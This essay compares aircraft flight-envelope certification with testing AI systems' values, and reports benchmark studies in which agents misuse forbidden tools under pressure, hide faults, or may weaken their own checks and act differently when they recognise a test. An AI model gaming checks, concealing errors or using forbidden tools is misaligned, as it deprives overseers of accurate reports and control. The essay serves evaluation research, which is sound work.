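# Flight envelopes and safety margins as a model for testing the values of AI systems

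## Envelopes, safety factors and tests of an AI's values

A flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed, altitude, weight and manoeuvring force that the manufacturer has shown to be safe for an aircraft and the regulator has approved. To establish it, engineers test the aircraft, or large parts of it, beyond the conditions airline pilots should meet, and the regulator then forbids pilots to go that far. Engineers treat many other structures, including pressure vessels, in much the same way.

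Developers of AI systems have a similar problem. They test how a system behaves in some situations and then release it into others, some more demanding than any in the tests. Aircraft engineers' approach is well documented, including how many seconds a wing must hold under load. Whether that approach carries over to AI depends on such details.

### Loads and the factor of safety

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners and other large aircraft under eCFR's *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards* (1964), a set of federal rules still regularly amended in 2026. The rules start from loads, which are demands on the structure such as the force of the air on a wing, the pressure in the cabin or the shock of a landing. Limit load is the greatest load the designers expect in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, which is 1.5 for most aircraft structure.

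Each of these loads has its own pass criteria. Up to limit load, the structure may bend, but the bending must not interfere with safe operation or leave harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load, the structure only has to hold for at least three seconds without failing, so a wing can pass even if it is too damaged to use again.

An invented airliner has a maximum take-off weight of 150,000 pounds. The forces on its wings in a manoeuvre depend on the load factor, which is the ratio of the aerodynamic force, measured at right angles to the length of the aircraft, to the aircraft's weight. The load factor is 1 in steady level flight and rises when the aircraft pulls hard out of a dive. The FAA's formula for the smallest limit load factor that a designer may use is 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds. For this aircraft the formula gives 2.25, but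 the rules also set a minimum of 2.5, which applies to every aircraft heavier than 50,000 pounds. The limit load factor is therefore 2.5, and the ultimate load factor is 1.5 times that, or 3.75. The wings hold up 375,000 pounds at limit load and 562,500 pounds at ultimate load. The crew's own limit may not exceed 2.5, so the airline pays for strength between 2.5 and 3.75 that it may never deliberately use.

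Structural engineers distinguish between a "factor of safety" and a "margin of safety". According to Kitplanes' *Stressing Structure*, an article for people who build their own aircraft, the factor is included in the strength requirement, and the margin is the strength a part has beyond that requirement. The usual formula for the margin is the part's strength divided by the required load, minus one. If a wing fitting on the invented airliner would break at a load factor of 4.125, and the requirement is 3.75, its margin is +0.10. A part is strong enough if its margin is zero or higher.

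"Margin" can also mean, more broadly, the distance between the approved conditions and the conditions at which engineers either expect failure or have ruled it out. This broader sense is the useful one for AI.

Real parts tend to break at higher loads than calculated because, according to Kitplanes, engineers assume the highest load, the weakest batch of material and a cautious method of analysis all at once. As a result, they can't calculate the load at which a part will actually fail, and have to break one to find out. This approach only works because somebody has measured the weakest batch. A standard handbook lists such values for metals, but AI developers have no comparable handbook for the minimum strength of a system's dispositions.

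### The order of the speeds

Speed limits follow the same logic in more steps. Suppose the invented airliner has a design dive speed of 400 knots, well above anything an airline needs, and its engineers design the structure for that speed. (All speeds here are equivalent airspeeds, which correct for air density, so a given figure means the same air pressure on the structure at any height.) The designer can satisfy the FAA by setting the design cruising speed at no more than 0.8 of the dive speed, or 320 knots here.

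The alternative method in eCFR's *§ 25.335 Design airspeeds* shows the purpose of the gap more clearly. The designer assumes that something upsets the aircraft in steady cruise, that it flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below the original one, and that the pilot then pulls up at a load factor of 1.5. The gap must be at least as large as the speed gained during this sequence, and larger if gusts, instrument errors and differences between airframes require it.

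Test pilots then dive the real aircraft to what is called the demonstrated flight diving speed, 390 knots in this example. The rules never define this speed precisely, according to the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD* (2020), and manufacturers and regulators have determined it in different ways. The FAA wants the gap between the crew's maximum operating limit speed and the demonstrated speed to be at least as large as the gap the designer had to leave between cruising and dive speeds, which is 80 knots in this aircraft. The test pilots stopped ten knots short of the design dive speed, so the maximum operating limit speed also drops by ten, from 320 to 310. Crews may not deliberately exceed this limit in climb, cruise or descent, except in authorised flight tests and pilot training.

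The design must also be free of flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy a wing or tail, up to 460 knots, 15 percent beyond the design dive speed. Nobody flies that fast, so engineers calculate whether flutter would occur and check the calculation against wind-tunnel models, measurements of how the airframe vibrates when they shake it on the ground, and what the test crew recorded in flights up to 390 knots.

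| Speed of the invented airliner | Knots | Who flies there | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum operating limit speed | 310 | Airline crews, as a ceiling | The gap below the speed shown in flight |
| Design cruising speed | 320 | Test crews | At most 0.8 of the design dive speed |
| Demonstrated flight diving speed | 390 | Test crews | Flight tests |
| Design dive speed | 400 | Nobody | Structural design |
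| Limit of required freedom from flutter | 460 | Nobody | Analysis, with ground, wind-tunnel and flight data |

The approved range, or operating envelope, is the combinations of conditions in which use is permitted. For speed, it stops at 310. The tested range, meaning the conditions that testers reached, stops at 390, and the analysis goes on to 460. Passengers therefore stay within what the test crew has flown, and the test crew stays within what the engineers have analysed. In aviation, the approved limit is below the tested limit, though people often summarise the idea as "tested to here, so safe to there" and picture the safe limit as the higher one.

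Both ranges involve more than one number. The FAA requires the structure to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on and within a boundary. The invented airliner must withstand a load factor of −1 (the air pressing the wings down with the full weight of the aircraft) at speeds up to 320 knots, but the required load factor shrinks steadily to zero at 400 knots. A load factor of −0.8 is therefore inside the design envelope at 300 knots and outside it at 360, where the limit is −0.5. Altitude, temperature, weight and balance have limits too. For several such variables, including wind and runway slope, the permitted extremes in the eCFR are the ones at which the manufacturer showed compliance.

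Exceeding the speed limit does not necessarily break the aircraft. Albright, who writes for other pilots, complains that some crews react to a slight overspeed so abruptly that people have been hurt, and he thinks it would help them to know how fast the aircraft flew in testing. Jets also have a separate limit on Mach number, their speed relative to that of sound. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the harmful effects of exceeding this limit set in gradually. Going a few hundredths over does a little harm, and crews must still keep to the limit. This gradual onset matters a great deal to the whole method.

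### Testing values instead of wings

An AI system's values, as the term is used here, are the dispositions that determine what it does when its instructions conflict, don't cover a situation or could be evaded. The term does not imply that the system has feelings or convictions. A value test checks whether those dispositions hold in a given situation, whereas a capability test checks what the system is able to do. What a system can do may differ completely from what it is disposed to do. For example, a system that could easily cheat but never does would score well on both tests, because it has the ability to cheat and the disposition not to.

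An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools. In a small hypothetical test of an agent's values, a developer gives it an hour to repair a faulty program so that the program's automatic checks pass. The agent has permission to edit the checks, and its instructions don't forbid weakening them. Testers run the test three hundred times with variations: a tighter deadline, a fault with no honest repair, a manager's message that contradicts the written policy. In every run, the agent either repairs the fault or reports that it could not.

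A customer now puts the same agent in charge of a whole computer system for a month. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The job is longer, and other changes come with that. By the third week the agent may be working from its own notes on instructions it no longer has in front of it, and it may hold passwords for jobs that ended long ago. It will have to judge some of its own work, including its mistakes. Small departures from policy, each of them harmless, will have had time to add up. The three hundred good results are little evidence of how the agent will behave in these conditions, just as three hundred flights at 310 knots are little evidence of how an aircraft will handle at 390, because repeating a test increases confidence in the tested range without extending it.

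Hours are probably the wrong unit for applying the aviation rule to an AI system. A developer who copied the rule literally would multiply the month of round-the-clock running, 720 hours, by 1.5 and test for 1,080 hours, or 45 days, which would be slow and expensive but feasible. However, the counterpart of load is how demanding a situation is for the system's values, and ten minutes alone with an administrator's password and an error to hide may well be more demanding than a month of renaming files.

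Some situations cannot be tested. Nobody will give an agent real control of a bank's payments just to see whether it abuses the position, and a simulated bank may be recognizable as a simulation. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how it behaves, a problem that does not arise with wings. An agent that can find security flaws unknown to any human also has options that no tester could have thought to stage. The designers of the invented airliner could look up how hard the air can push, because the atmosphere existed before the aircraft and does not adapt to it. A very capable AI system partly creates the conditions it will work in, so "the greatest load expected in service" is much harder to estimate.

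Some newer airliners have flight-control functions that limit speed and that the pilot cannot override. When these functions are working normally, a test crew may never reach its target diving speed. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee report proposed letting testers disable or modify the protection for such flights. Similarly, someone who tests an AI agent with every outside filter and monitor running learns mostly about the filters and monitors.

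### The question for values

What would have to be true, and what would someone have to do, for tests of an AI's values up to one limit to show that the values are safe up to another?

The aircraft case depends on four facts, and for an AI's values the equivalent of each is open to doubt. Engineers can measure two loads and say which is greater. A wing on a test rig behaves as it would in the air. Trouble usually gives warning, and the FAA requires flight tests for flutter to show no large and rapid loss of damping as the aircraft nears its top tested speed. Finally, the aircraft that the airline flies is the same as the one the engineers tested, apart from small variations in production. A disposition such as honesty, once trained into an AI, may hold across situations as a metal's stiffness does, or it may be closer to a set of habits, each tied to the circumstances that formed it. Good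 results on one-hour tasks are consistent with both possibilities.

Anyone building the argument would have to measure how far a new situation departs from the tested ones, estimate the hardest conditions expected in use, set the size of the margin and test out to it. The next step is envelope expansion, in which testers move outward from safe conditions in small steps and check the data before each one. Any claim that goes beyond the tests would need the support of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a stated use in stated conditions. After approval, somebody has to keep the system inside its range and decide when the approval no longer holds. It is still unclear how much, if anything, margins can establish about values.

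## Measuring how far a situation departs from the tested ones

The invented airliner has a gap of 80 knots between the highest speed its crews may fly and the highest speed its test pilots reached. This gap works as a safety margin because speed is easy to measure and flying faster puts more strain on the airframe. A developer who wants a margin for an AI system's values needs a quantity that is also easy to measure and that rises as situations put more strain on those values. Most of the obvious candidates lack at least one of these properties.

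A measure of how far a situation departs from the tested ones has to meet two conditions, order and continuity. Order means that good conduct is at least as hard in situations that score higher on the measure, so testers can count a pass on a harder test as a pass on an easier one. Without order, a system may fail in easy cases that nobody tested. Continuity means that a small change in the measure brings only a small change in conduct, so testers can use two results to infer something about the situations between them. If conduct can change abruptly, a system can pass both tests and still fail somewhere in between.

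### Both conditions on the aircraft's diagram

Engineers plot an aircraft's structural limits on a diagram of load factor against airspeed. CustomsMobile's *Flight maneuvering envelope* reproduces the federal strength rule, which applies to infinitely many points on and inside the diagram's boundary, so engineers cannot test them all.

Suppose the invented airliner stalls at 130 knots in level flight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so below about 206 knots the wings stall before they can produce a load factor of 2.5. The top edge of the diagram therefore runs at 2.5 from 206 knots to the design dive speed of 400 knots, where the right-hand edge drops to zero. The boundary then slopes down to −1 at 320 knots, and the bottom edge runs back at −1 to the speed where the wings stall under negative load. PilotFriend's *Flight envelope* reprints an older rule for small aircraft that describes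 much the same edges in words.

Engineers can learn most of what they need from the corners of the diagram because of how forces add up. In many parts of the structure, the force is roughly the sum of one amount proportional to the load factor and another proportional to the square of the speed. For example, a hypothetical wing fitting might carry 10n + 2(V/100)² units of force, where n is the load factor and V is the speed in knots. At 400 knots and a load factor of 2.5, it carries 25 + 32, or 57 units. Slowing down or pulling less hard reduces the force, so a fitting that survives this corner survives the rest of the diagram.

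In another fitting the two effects oppose each other, and the force is −10n + 2(V/100)². This fitting carries only 7 units at the corner that was worst for the neighbouring one, but 32 at 400 knots with a load factor of zero. Conditions can therefore be ranked by severity for each part separately, but no single point is hardest for the whole aircraft. A force that adds up in this way always peaks at one of the envelope's five corners, so engineers who check all five have covered the points inside. They also check points along the edges, because real forces depart from the simple sum, especially near the speed of sound.

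Flight testers openly rely on continuity. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the force a pilot needs on the controls to pitch the aircraft up or down must not reverse. The manufacturer may test this at load factors from 0 to 2.0 and extrapolate to −1 and +2.5, but if the force comes close to reversing in those flights, the test crew must fly the remaining range as well.

### Parnas's argument about software

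David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, argued in the essays *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that engineers cannot test software this way. He wrote them while on a panel advising the US government about computers for a planned missile defence, and submitted them with his resignation.

He first explained that older engineering is reliable because a continuous system, such as a beam, has "no hidden surprises" within its normal operating range, where small changes in input produce small changes in output. An engineer who keeps every component within that range can trust a modest number of tests.

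Systems built from switches lack this continuity, but the early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have vast numbers of states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has far more states than chips, and its parts don't repeat. Changing one character of the input may send a program down a different branch, so a correct result for one input doesn't guarantee a correct result for a similar one. Parnas thought this difference was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

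The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) draws the same contrast and includes an example from a car's electronics. If the radio was on and the driver pressed the brake while a rear window was moving, the air bags went off. Each of these actions is undemanding, so testers who worked up from gentle to violent driving would have had no particular reason to try the combination. Simulation tools exposed the fault before the maker had to recall any cars.

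### Where neural networks stand

Neural networks are software, but they have some of the continuity that Parnas thought software lacked. A language model converts text into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. A slight change to the numbers inside the model shifts the probabilities only slightly.

A small change in a situation can cause a large change in an AI system's behavior. Text is discrete, so replacing one word in an instruction can greatly change the system's internal activations. The system's actions are also discrete. An agent that always takes its most probable action will switch from reporting a fault to hiding it when the probability of hiding rises from 49 to 51 percent, and the fault then stays hidden for the rest of the job. Small changes in training can have large effects too. For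 example, fine-tuning on a narrow task may change a system's behavior broadly.

A continuous curve can also be very steep, so the tester needs a limit on the slope. Suppose the rate of misconduct can change by at most two percentage points per step of load, and a system misbehaves in 1 percent of runs at step 3 and again at step 5. At step 4 the rate can't be above 3 percent. If the rate could change by 50 points per step, it could be as high as 51 percent at step 4, and the same two results would be of little use. Engineers can calculate such limits for a wing from the stiffness of the metal, but testers have to estimate them for a language model's values by experiment, with tests close enough together to detect a steep stretch.

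Parnas also described mixed systems, such as a circuit with a few diodes. Engineers list the small number of states the diodes can be in and treat behaviour as continuous within each state. AI agents fit this description fairly well, provided the tester measures how often an agent does something over many runs and looks for the points where it switches from one rule of conduct to another.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found some places where a model's behavior changes abruptly. Models chose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens of play money and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens, so abruptly that the researchers could not place the switch any more precisely. A tester who had stopped at 9 tokens would have seen no sign of it. The tester could have predicted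 this switch with simple arithmetic, because the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for honesty.

The same researchers also put the choices into realistic stories and reworded the stories. When a story stated a fixed consequence, such as regulators seizing a bank below some threshold, rewording moved the switching point by 1 to 6 percent of the scale. When a story left open whether the model should maximise a figure or hold back, rewording moved it by 15 to 24 percent. They tentatively suggest, based on three cases of each kind, that in the open stories the model chooses anew each time which norm to apply. If that is right, the sudden changes occur where two norms compete, and tests are more useful there than where one norm clearly applies.

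### Counting hours, messages and actions

Simple counts are the easiest candidates to measure. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the job, or the time the system spends on it. Conversation length is the number of messages or the amount of text. Unsupervised actions are the steps an agent takes between human checks.

All of these tend to cause more problems as they grow, as in the agent's month-long job, and a model's trained persona may drift as well. But failure also becomes more likely as the number of actions grows, even if the actions get no harder. If an agent has a fixed chance p of misbehaving at each action, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in n independent actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, this is about 10 percent for 100 actions and 95 percent for 3,000.

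The number of actions in a run measures exposure, which aircraft engineers keep separate from load by counting flight hours as well as measuring forces. It counts as a load only if p, the chance of misconduct per action, rises as the run goes on. A tester can check this by comparing the rate of misconduct among early actions with the rate among late ones.

The rate may not rise with length, because a long conversation in which a user clarifies an ambiguous instruction makes good conduct easier. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios that included escalation over several turns, and found tendencies that single-turn tests miss. But escalation adds provocation as well as turns, so before attributing these tendencies to length, a tester would want to run the same number of turns without provocation.

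### Stakes

Stakes are the size of what can go wrong, measured in money, people harmed, or irreversible damage. Money is the easiest to grade. Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times its average value, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. At each average value, they offered 41 sure amounts, 50 times each, and calculated how much of the average winnings a model would give up for certainty.

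Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 percent at $10 and about 15 percent at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 percent to 24 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8 percent. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of zero throughout.

For the first four models, this is close to how a load should behave. The effect runs in one direction, and if it is spread evenly along the scale, Opus 5 gives up less than two further percentage points for each tenfold rise in stakes. A tester who had stopped at $100,000 could make a fair guess about behavior at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol also shows why the larger sums are worth testing. In the small token game, rewording barely affected it and it was almost perfectly risk-neutral. It became cautious only as the sums grew.

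Whether extra caution is bad conduct depends on the client. Extra caution would lose money for a fund manager who wants an agent to be neutral about risk, while someone investing a pension might be grateful for it. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what an agent does when it could break a rule.

Stakes fail the order condition outright for honesty and confidentiality. In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security. Both versions fell on the same side of every exception in the professional rules, so the right answer never changed. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times.

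On average, the models did better when the stakes were high (93.7 percent) than when they were low (83.4 percent). The most extreme case was Llama 3.1 70B on medical honesty, which scored 100 percent at high stakes and 8.8 percent at low stakes. A tester who assumed that high stakes were harder, and that a model that passed there would also pass at low stakes, would have approved a model that almost never discloses what it should when the matter seems minor.

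The direction reverses for medical confidentiality, where ten of the 12 models did worse at high stakes and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 percent to 30.0. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi interpret both results as models disclosing more as a matter appears more serious. This improves honesty but weakens confidentiality, much as conditions at one corner of the flight diagram increase the load on one fitting and reduce it on another. As engineers do, testers can test both ends of the scale for each value separately.

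The experiment covers only the two ends, though, so it doesn't show whether conduct changes steadily between them. Its 144 scenarios are 18 basic situations in eight versions each, so a very large gap for one value in one profession may rest on only one or two situations. The three language models that did the grading agreed only moderately, but the overall gap stayed between 9.2 and 11.3 points whichever grader the researchers used.

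Testing only the corners also depends on effects adding up, which a tester needs to check when varying two quantities at once. Mikaelson and colleagues changed both who received the tokens and what the tokens were worth, and concluded that the two effects add, but their comparisons don't test this. Gemini, for example, switched to the sure amount 0.39 tokens earlier when it played for a person instead of itself, and another 0.67 earlier when that person's tokens stood for money, for a total of 1.06. The second change is measured from where the first ended, so the two would sum to the total however the model behaved. Checking whether the effects add would require the missing case, in which the model's own tokens stand for money.

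Elsewhere in the same experiment, the effects did not simply add. Claude Sonnet 5 treated itself and another AI alike in the plain game, but when the tokens stood for computing power, it was more cautious for the other AI by 0.22 tokens. The difference is small, but it shows that two quantities that each look harmless alone need to be tested together.

### Pressure and temptation

Pressure seems the most direct counterpart of load because it pushes an agent towards bad conduct. Researchers usually write it into the prompt, as a deadline or an impatient manager. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes this from pressure that builds up during a task, as the permitted actions become slower, more expensive or impossible. Two agents running on the same model can therefore face different levels of pressure if their tasks go differently. This suggests that pressure is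 better measured by what the agent loses by behaving well, in time, money or unfinished work, than by the tone of a message.

The direction of the effect is fairly consistent. *MemeEconomy* (2026) compares ten models under normal and desperate economic conditions. Harmful choices rose in all ten, by 14.8 percentage points on average, though by only 6.9 points for Mistral-Small. If each model were equally likely to move either way, all ten would move in the same direction about once in 500 tries. However, the comparison covers only two points on the scale of economic conditions.

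*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses 13 levels of pressure. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a job, a permitted tool and a forbidden tool, and explicitly warns of the harm the forbidden tool would do. The permitted tool always returns an error. After at most 12 turns, the agent receives a more pressing message, often from a more senior sender, and this continues until it uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour.

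Across 12 models, the average rate of misuse was 18.6 percent before any pressure message and 46.9 percent by the last message. Sehwag and colleagues then repeated the runs with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool, without changing the tool's function or the warnings. The table shows the results for six of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Misuse before any pressure message (%) | Misuse by the highest pressure (%) | Misuse by the highest pressure, harmless tool name (%) |
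|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe when tested without pressure, so that test alone gives no basis for choosing between them. At the highest pressure level, their scores are more than 65 points apart.

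The rise is hard to interpret. A run ends at the first misuse, and the total at each level includes all earlier failures, so the curve can never fall. Each level also adds a round of turns with the whole history still visible, so pressure and conversation length increase together.

The formula for repeated chances shows roughly how much this could matter. GPT-4o misused the tool in 4.7 percent of runs in the opening round. If that chance stayed the same in each of 13 rounds and pressure had no effect, the total would reach 46.5 percent, and the actual total was 46.1 percent. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash ended above the figure this calculation gives.

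The calculation is crude. Some scenarios probably tempt a model every time and others never do, which would make the total rise more slowly even without pressure. More than 90 percent of GPT-4o's misuse also came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. Pressure may well matter a great deal, but these totals can't separate its effect from that of repetition. Starting fresh runs at every pressure level would make that possible.

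The scale also has problems at both ends. The baseline already puts pressure on the agent, because the permitted tool is failing and behaving well means giving up the whole job. The top of the scale includes progress checks every second, which may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

The tool names are a more serious difficulty. o4-mini's rate rose from 7.8 percent to 15.8 percent over all 12 steps of pressure, and then to 59.3 percent when the tools were given harmless names. If renaming the tools raises the rate more than the entire pressure scale does, a tester who knows only a situation's position on that scale knows little about what the model will do.

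### Distance from the training data, and new options

Machine-learning researchers define distance more generally, as how improbable a situation is given the data the system learned from. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that developers of most language models don't publish that data, so outsiders can't measure the distance directly. Researchers use substitutes such as the model's uncertainty, or how far its internal numbers for a new input are from those for familiar inputs.

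Plaut's example from the video game CoinRun shows that a situation's distance from the tested ones can be a poor guide to how an agent will behave. An agent learned to jump over obstacles and collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end of training it succeeded about 95 percent of the time. When researchers changed only the coin's position, a small difference on the screen, the agent ignored the coin and headed for the right-hand wall as skilfully as before.

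Plaut and his colleagues then let the agent hand over control to a better player when the situation seemed unfamiliar. Handing over whenever the agent had low confidence in its next move worked moderately well. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over at random.

A large departure from the tested situations, however, can be harmless. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep their rank in willingness to take risks across three very different tasks, which include steering a drone and deciding which patients to treat first. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that risk aversion trained into fairly small models persists in situations unlike those in the training. Both results count against the view that dispositions are only habits tied to the circumstances that formed them.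 But they concern only attitudes to risk, and the ranking in the first paper could stay the same even if every model became more reckless.

Novelty of options is the number of actions available to a system that had no counterpart in any test. A tester can get a first estimate in an afternoon, without statistics, by comparing the tools and permissions in use with those in the tests. New options are a good reason to run more tests, but their number is a poor measure of how demanding a situation is, because ten new ways to format a report are less of a temptation than one new way to switch off a log. The renamed tools in PropensityBench also suggest that changing an old option's description can lead a system to treat it as new.

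### What a tester must show before calling a quantity a load

None of these candidates is a load for every value and every system, but one may still qualify for a particular value in a particular system. Take the agent that repairs faulty programs and has permission to edit the automatic checks. Its developer wants to use, as a load, the share of its score that the agent forfeits by honestly reporting that it could not repair the fault, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20. To justify this, the developer should show that:

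1. Someone who has not seen the results can work out the quantity from the situation alone. If testers call a situation demanding because the agent failed in it, the measure is circular.
2. Nothing else changes along with it. Each level gets fresh runs, with the same tools, wording and length of history.
3. Misconduct never falls as the quantity rises, beyond what chance would explain. This has to hold for each value and each kind of task separately, and the easy end needs as many runs as the hard end. Three hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 percent.
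4. Results at some levels predict the results between them. The developer could fit a curve to the rates at 0, 40, 80 and 100 percent, write down predictions for 20 and 60, and only then run those levels. A clear miss means that conduct switches somewhere in the gap.
5. Changes that ought to be irrelevant, such as a new name for a tool, alter conduct less than one step of the quantity does.
6. If the argument uses two loads, the effects hold when both are high at once.

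A quantity that fails the order check may still be useful if conduct changes in one direction for each value, because the developer can test both ends. If it fails the continuity check, the results apply only to the levels tested, and the approval has to list each one. A quantity that passes all six checks is a load for this agent and this value, over the levels tested. The developer can't tell from testing the agent whether real jobs stay within those levels.

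## Estimating the hardest conditions expected in use

A developer who has found a usable load still has to estimate how high it will get in real jobs. Aircraft engineers face the same problem with limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, because they design a wing years before it flies through its worst storm. They estimate how severe that storm will be from records of ordinary flights.

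### Gusts and exceedance curves

The loads on a wing come mainly from manoeuvres and gusts. Pilots choose their manoeuvres, so the FAA can set a limit load factor by formula (2.5 for the invented airliner) and require crews to stay within it. This limit is a good estimate of the hardest manoeuvres in use partly because crews obey it. No rule can limit gusts, so engineers estimate them from data.

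Early recorders on airliners captured only the larger loads, while later ones captured the full history of each flight. Engineers use these records to draw an exceedance curve, which plots how often the load exceeds each level. Suppose recorders on earlier aircraft covered 100,000 flight hours, and gusts exceeded 16 feet per second 1,000 times, 24 feet per second 100 times, 32 feet per second ten times and 40 feet per second once. Each extra 8 feet per second makes a gust ten times rarer, so the points form a straight line when the counts are plotted on a logarithmic scale. A fleet of 200 aircraft that fly 50,000 hours each will fly 10 million hours in total, 100 times as many as the records cover. Extending the line by two more steps gives an estimate that gusts should exceed 56 feet per second about once in the life of the fleet.

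Extending a line beyond its last point is risky, but extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives some justification for it. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of curves, whatever the distribution of the ordinary values. In the Gumbel family, each tenfold increase in the number of observations raises the expected maximum by about the same amount, as in the example. Press applied the theory to load data from commercial airliners in *The Application of the Statistical Theory of Extreme Values to Gust-Load Problems* (1950), written at the NACA, the US agency that preceded NASA. His estimates of how often aircraft meet the larger loads agreed better with the data than those of earlier analyses. But wind turbine designers, who also extrapolate from limited records, find that the result is fairly sensitive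 to the choice of curve and to chance in the data.

The FAA specifies the gust for airliners, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the extrapolation. In the eCFR, the reference gust at sea level is 56 feet per second for speeds between the design speed for maximum gust intensity and the design cruising speed. (The invented figures were chosen to give the same number.) A manufacturer has to consider gusts that reach their peak over distances from 30 to 350 feet and find the worst one for each load, because a sharp gust may be hardest on one part of the airframe and a long, slow one on another.

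The gust specification has changed several times, although the atmosphere has not. The FAA's *Revised Discrete Gust Load Design Requirements* (1994) proposed tuning the gust to the aircraft, to give the rule "a more rational basis". In 2014 the FAA added gusts from other directions for aircraft with engines on the wings. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* for the Airbus A380, a set of special conditions, treat the aircraft's size as a novel feature under the gust rule. An estimate of the hardest conditions therefore depends on the aircraft's design as well as on the weather.

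The most demanding situation in all the queries or tasks of a deployment is an AI system's counterpart of the worst gust. Ideally a developer would draw an exceedance curve of demand from usage logs, but few quantities qualify as the load that such a curve requires. Researchers have instead measured the response, meaning how often a model misbehaves, or how likely it is to misbehave on each query. Engineers can reuse a gust record for every later aircraft because they calculate each airframe's response separately, but a record of misconduct applies to only one model and becomes much less useful when the developer retrains it.

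### What clean tests can rule out

The simplest approach is to run many tests that resemble real use and count the failures. Suppose a model has no failures in n independent trials. If it fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

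After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the system handles 100 million queries a day, the tests can't rule out 30,000 failures a day, though the true number may be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, as many queries as the system handles in three days.

The bound also requires the grader to catch every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 60,000 failures a day.

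Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of critical flight systems to happen less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show by black-box testing that software has a very low failure rate. In black-box testing, testers feed a program inputs and check its outputs without looking inside. If the probability of failure is one in a billion per ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would have to run one copy for more than a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114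 years, before they could expect to see a single failure.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data on a program whose failure rate dropped with each repair. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a test with no failures. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. A tester who wants the same chance of surviving a billion hours must first see a billion hours without failure, or start with other strong grounds for confidence. For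 a wing, those grounds come from physics and measurements of the metal.

AI developers have one advantage over flight-software engineers: they can run short queries in parallel and far faster than real time, so they may be able to run millions of tests. This advantage mostly disappears for long jobs. Ten thousand month-long jobs would take more than 800 years of running time, spread over however many copies the developer can pay for. Even if none of them went badly, that wouldn't rule out a rate of 3 bad jobs in 10,000.

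Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They concede that cheap computing now lets testers simulate far more operation than before, but add that testing is then limited by how far the simulated environment and the automatic checker can be trusted. For value tests, the checker is often another language model. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable have often turned out to be wrong.

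### Forecasting the worst query

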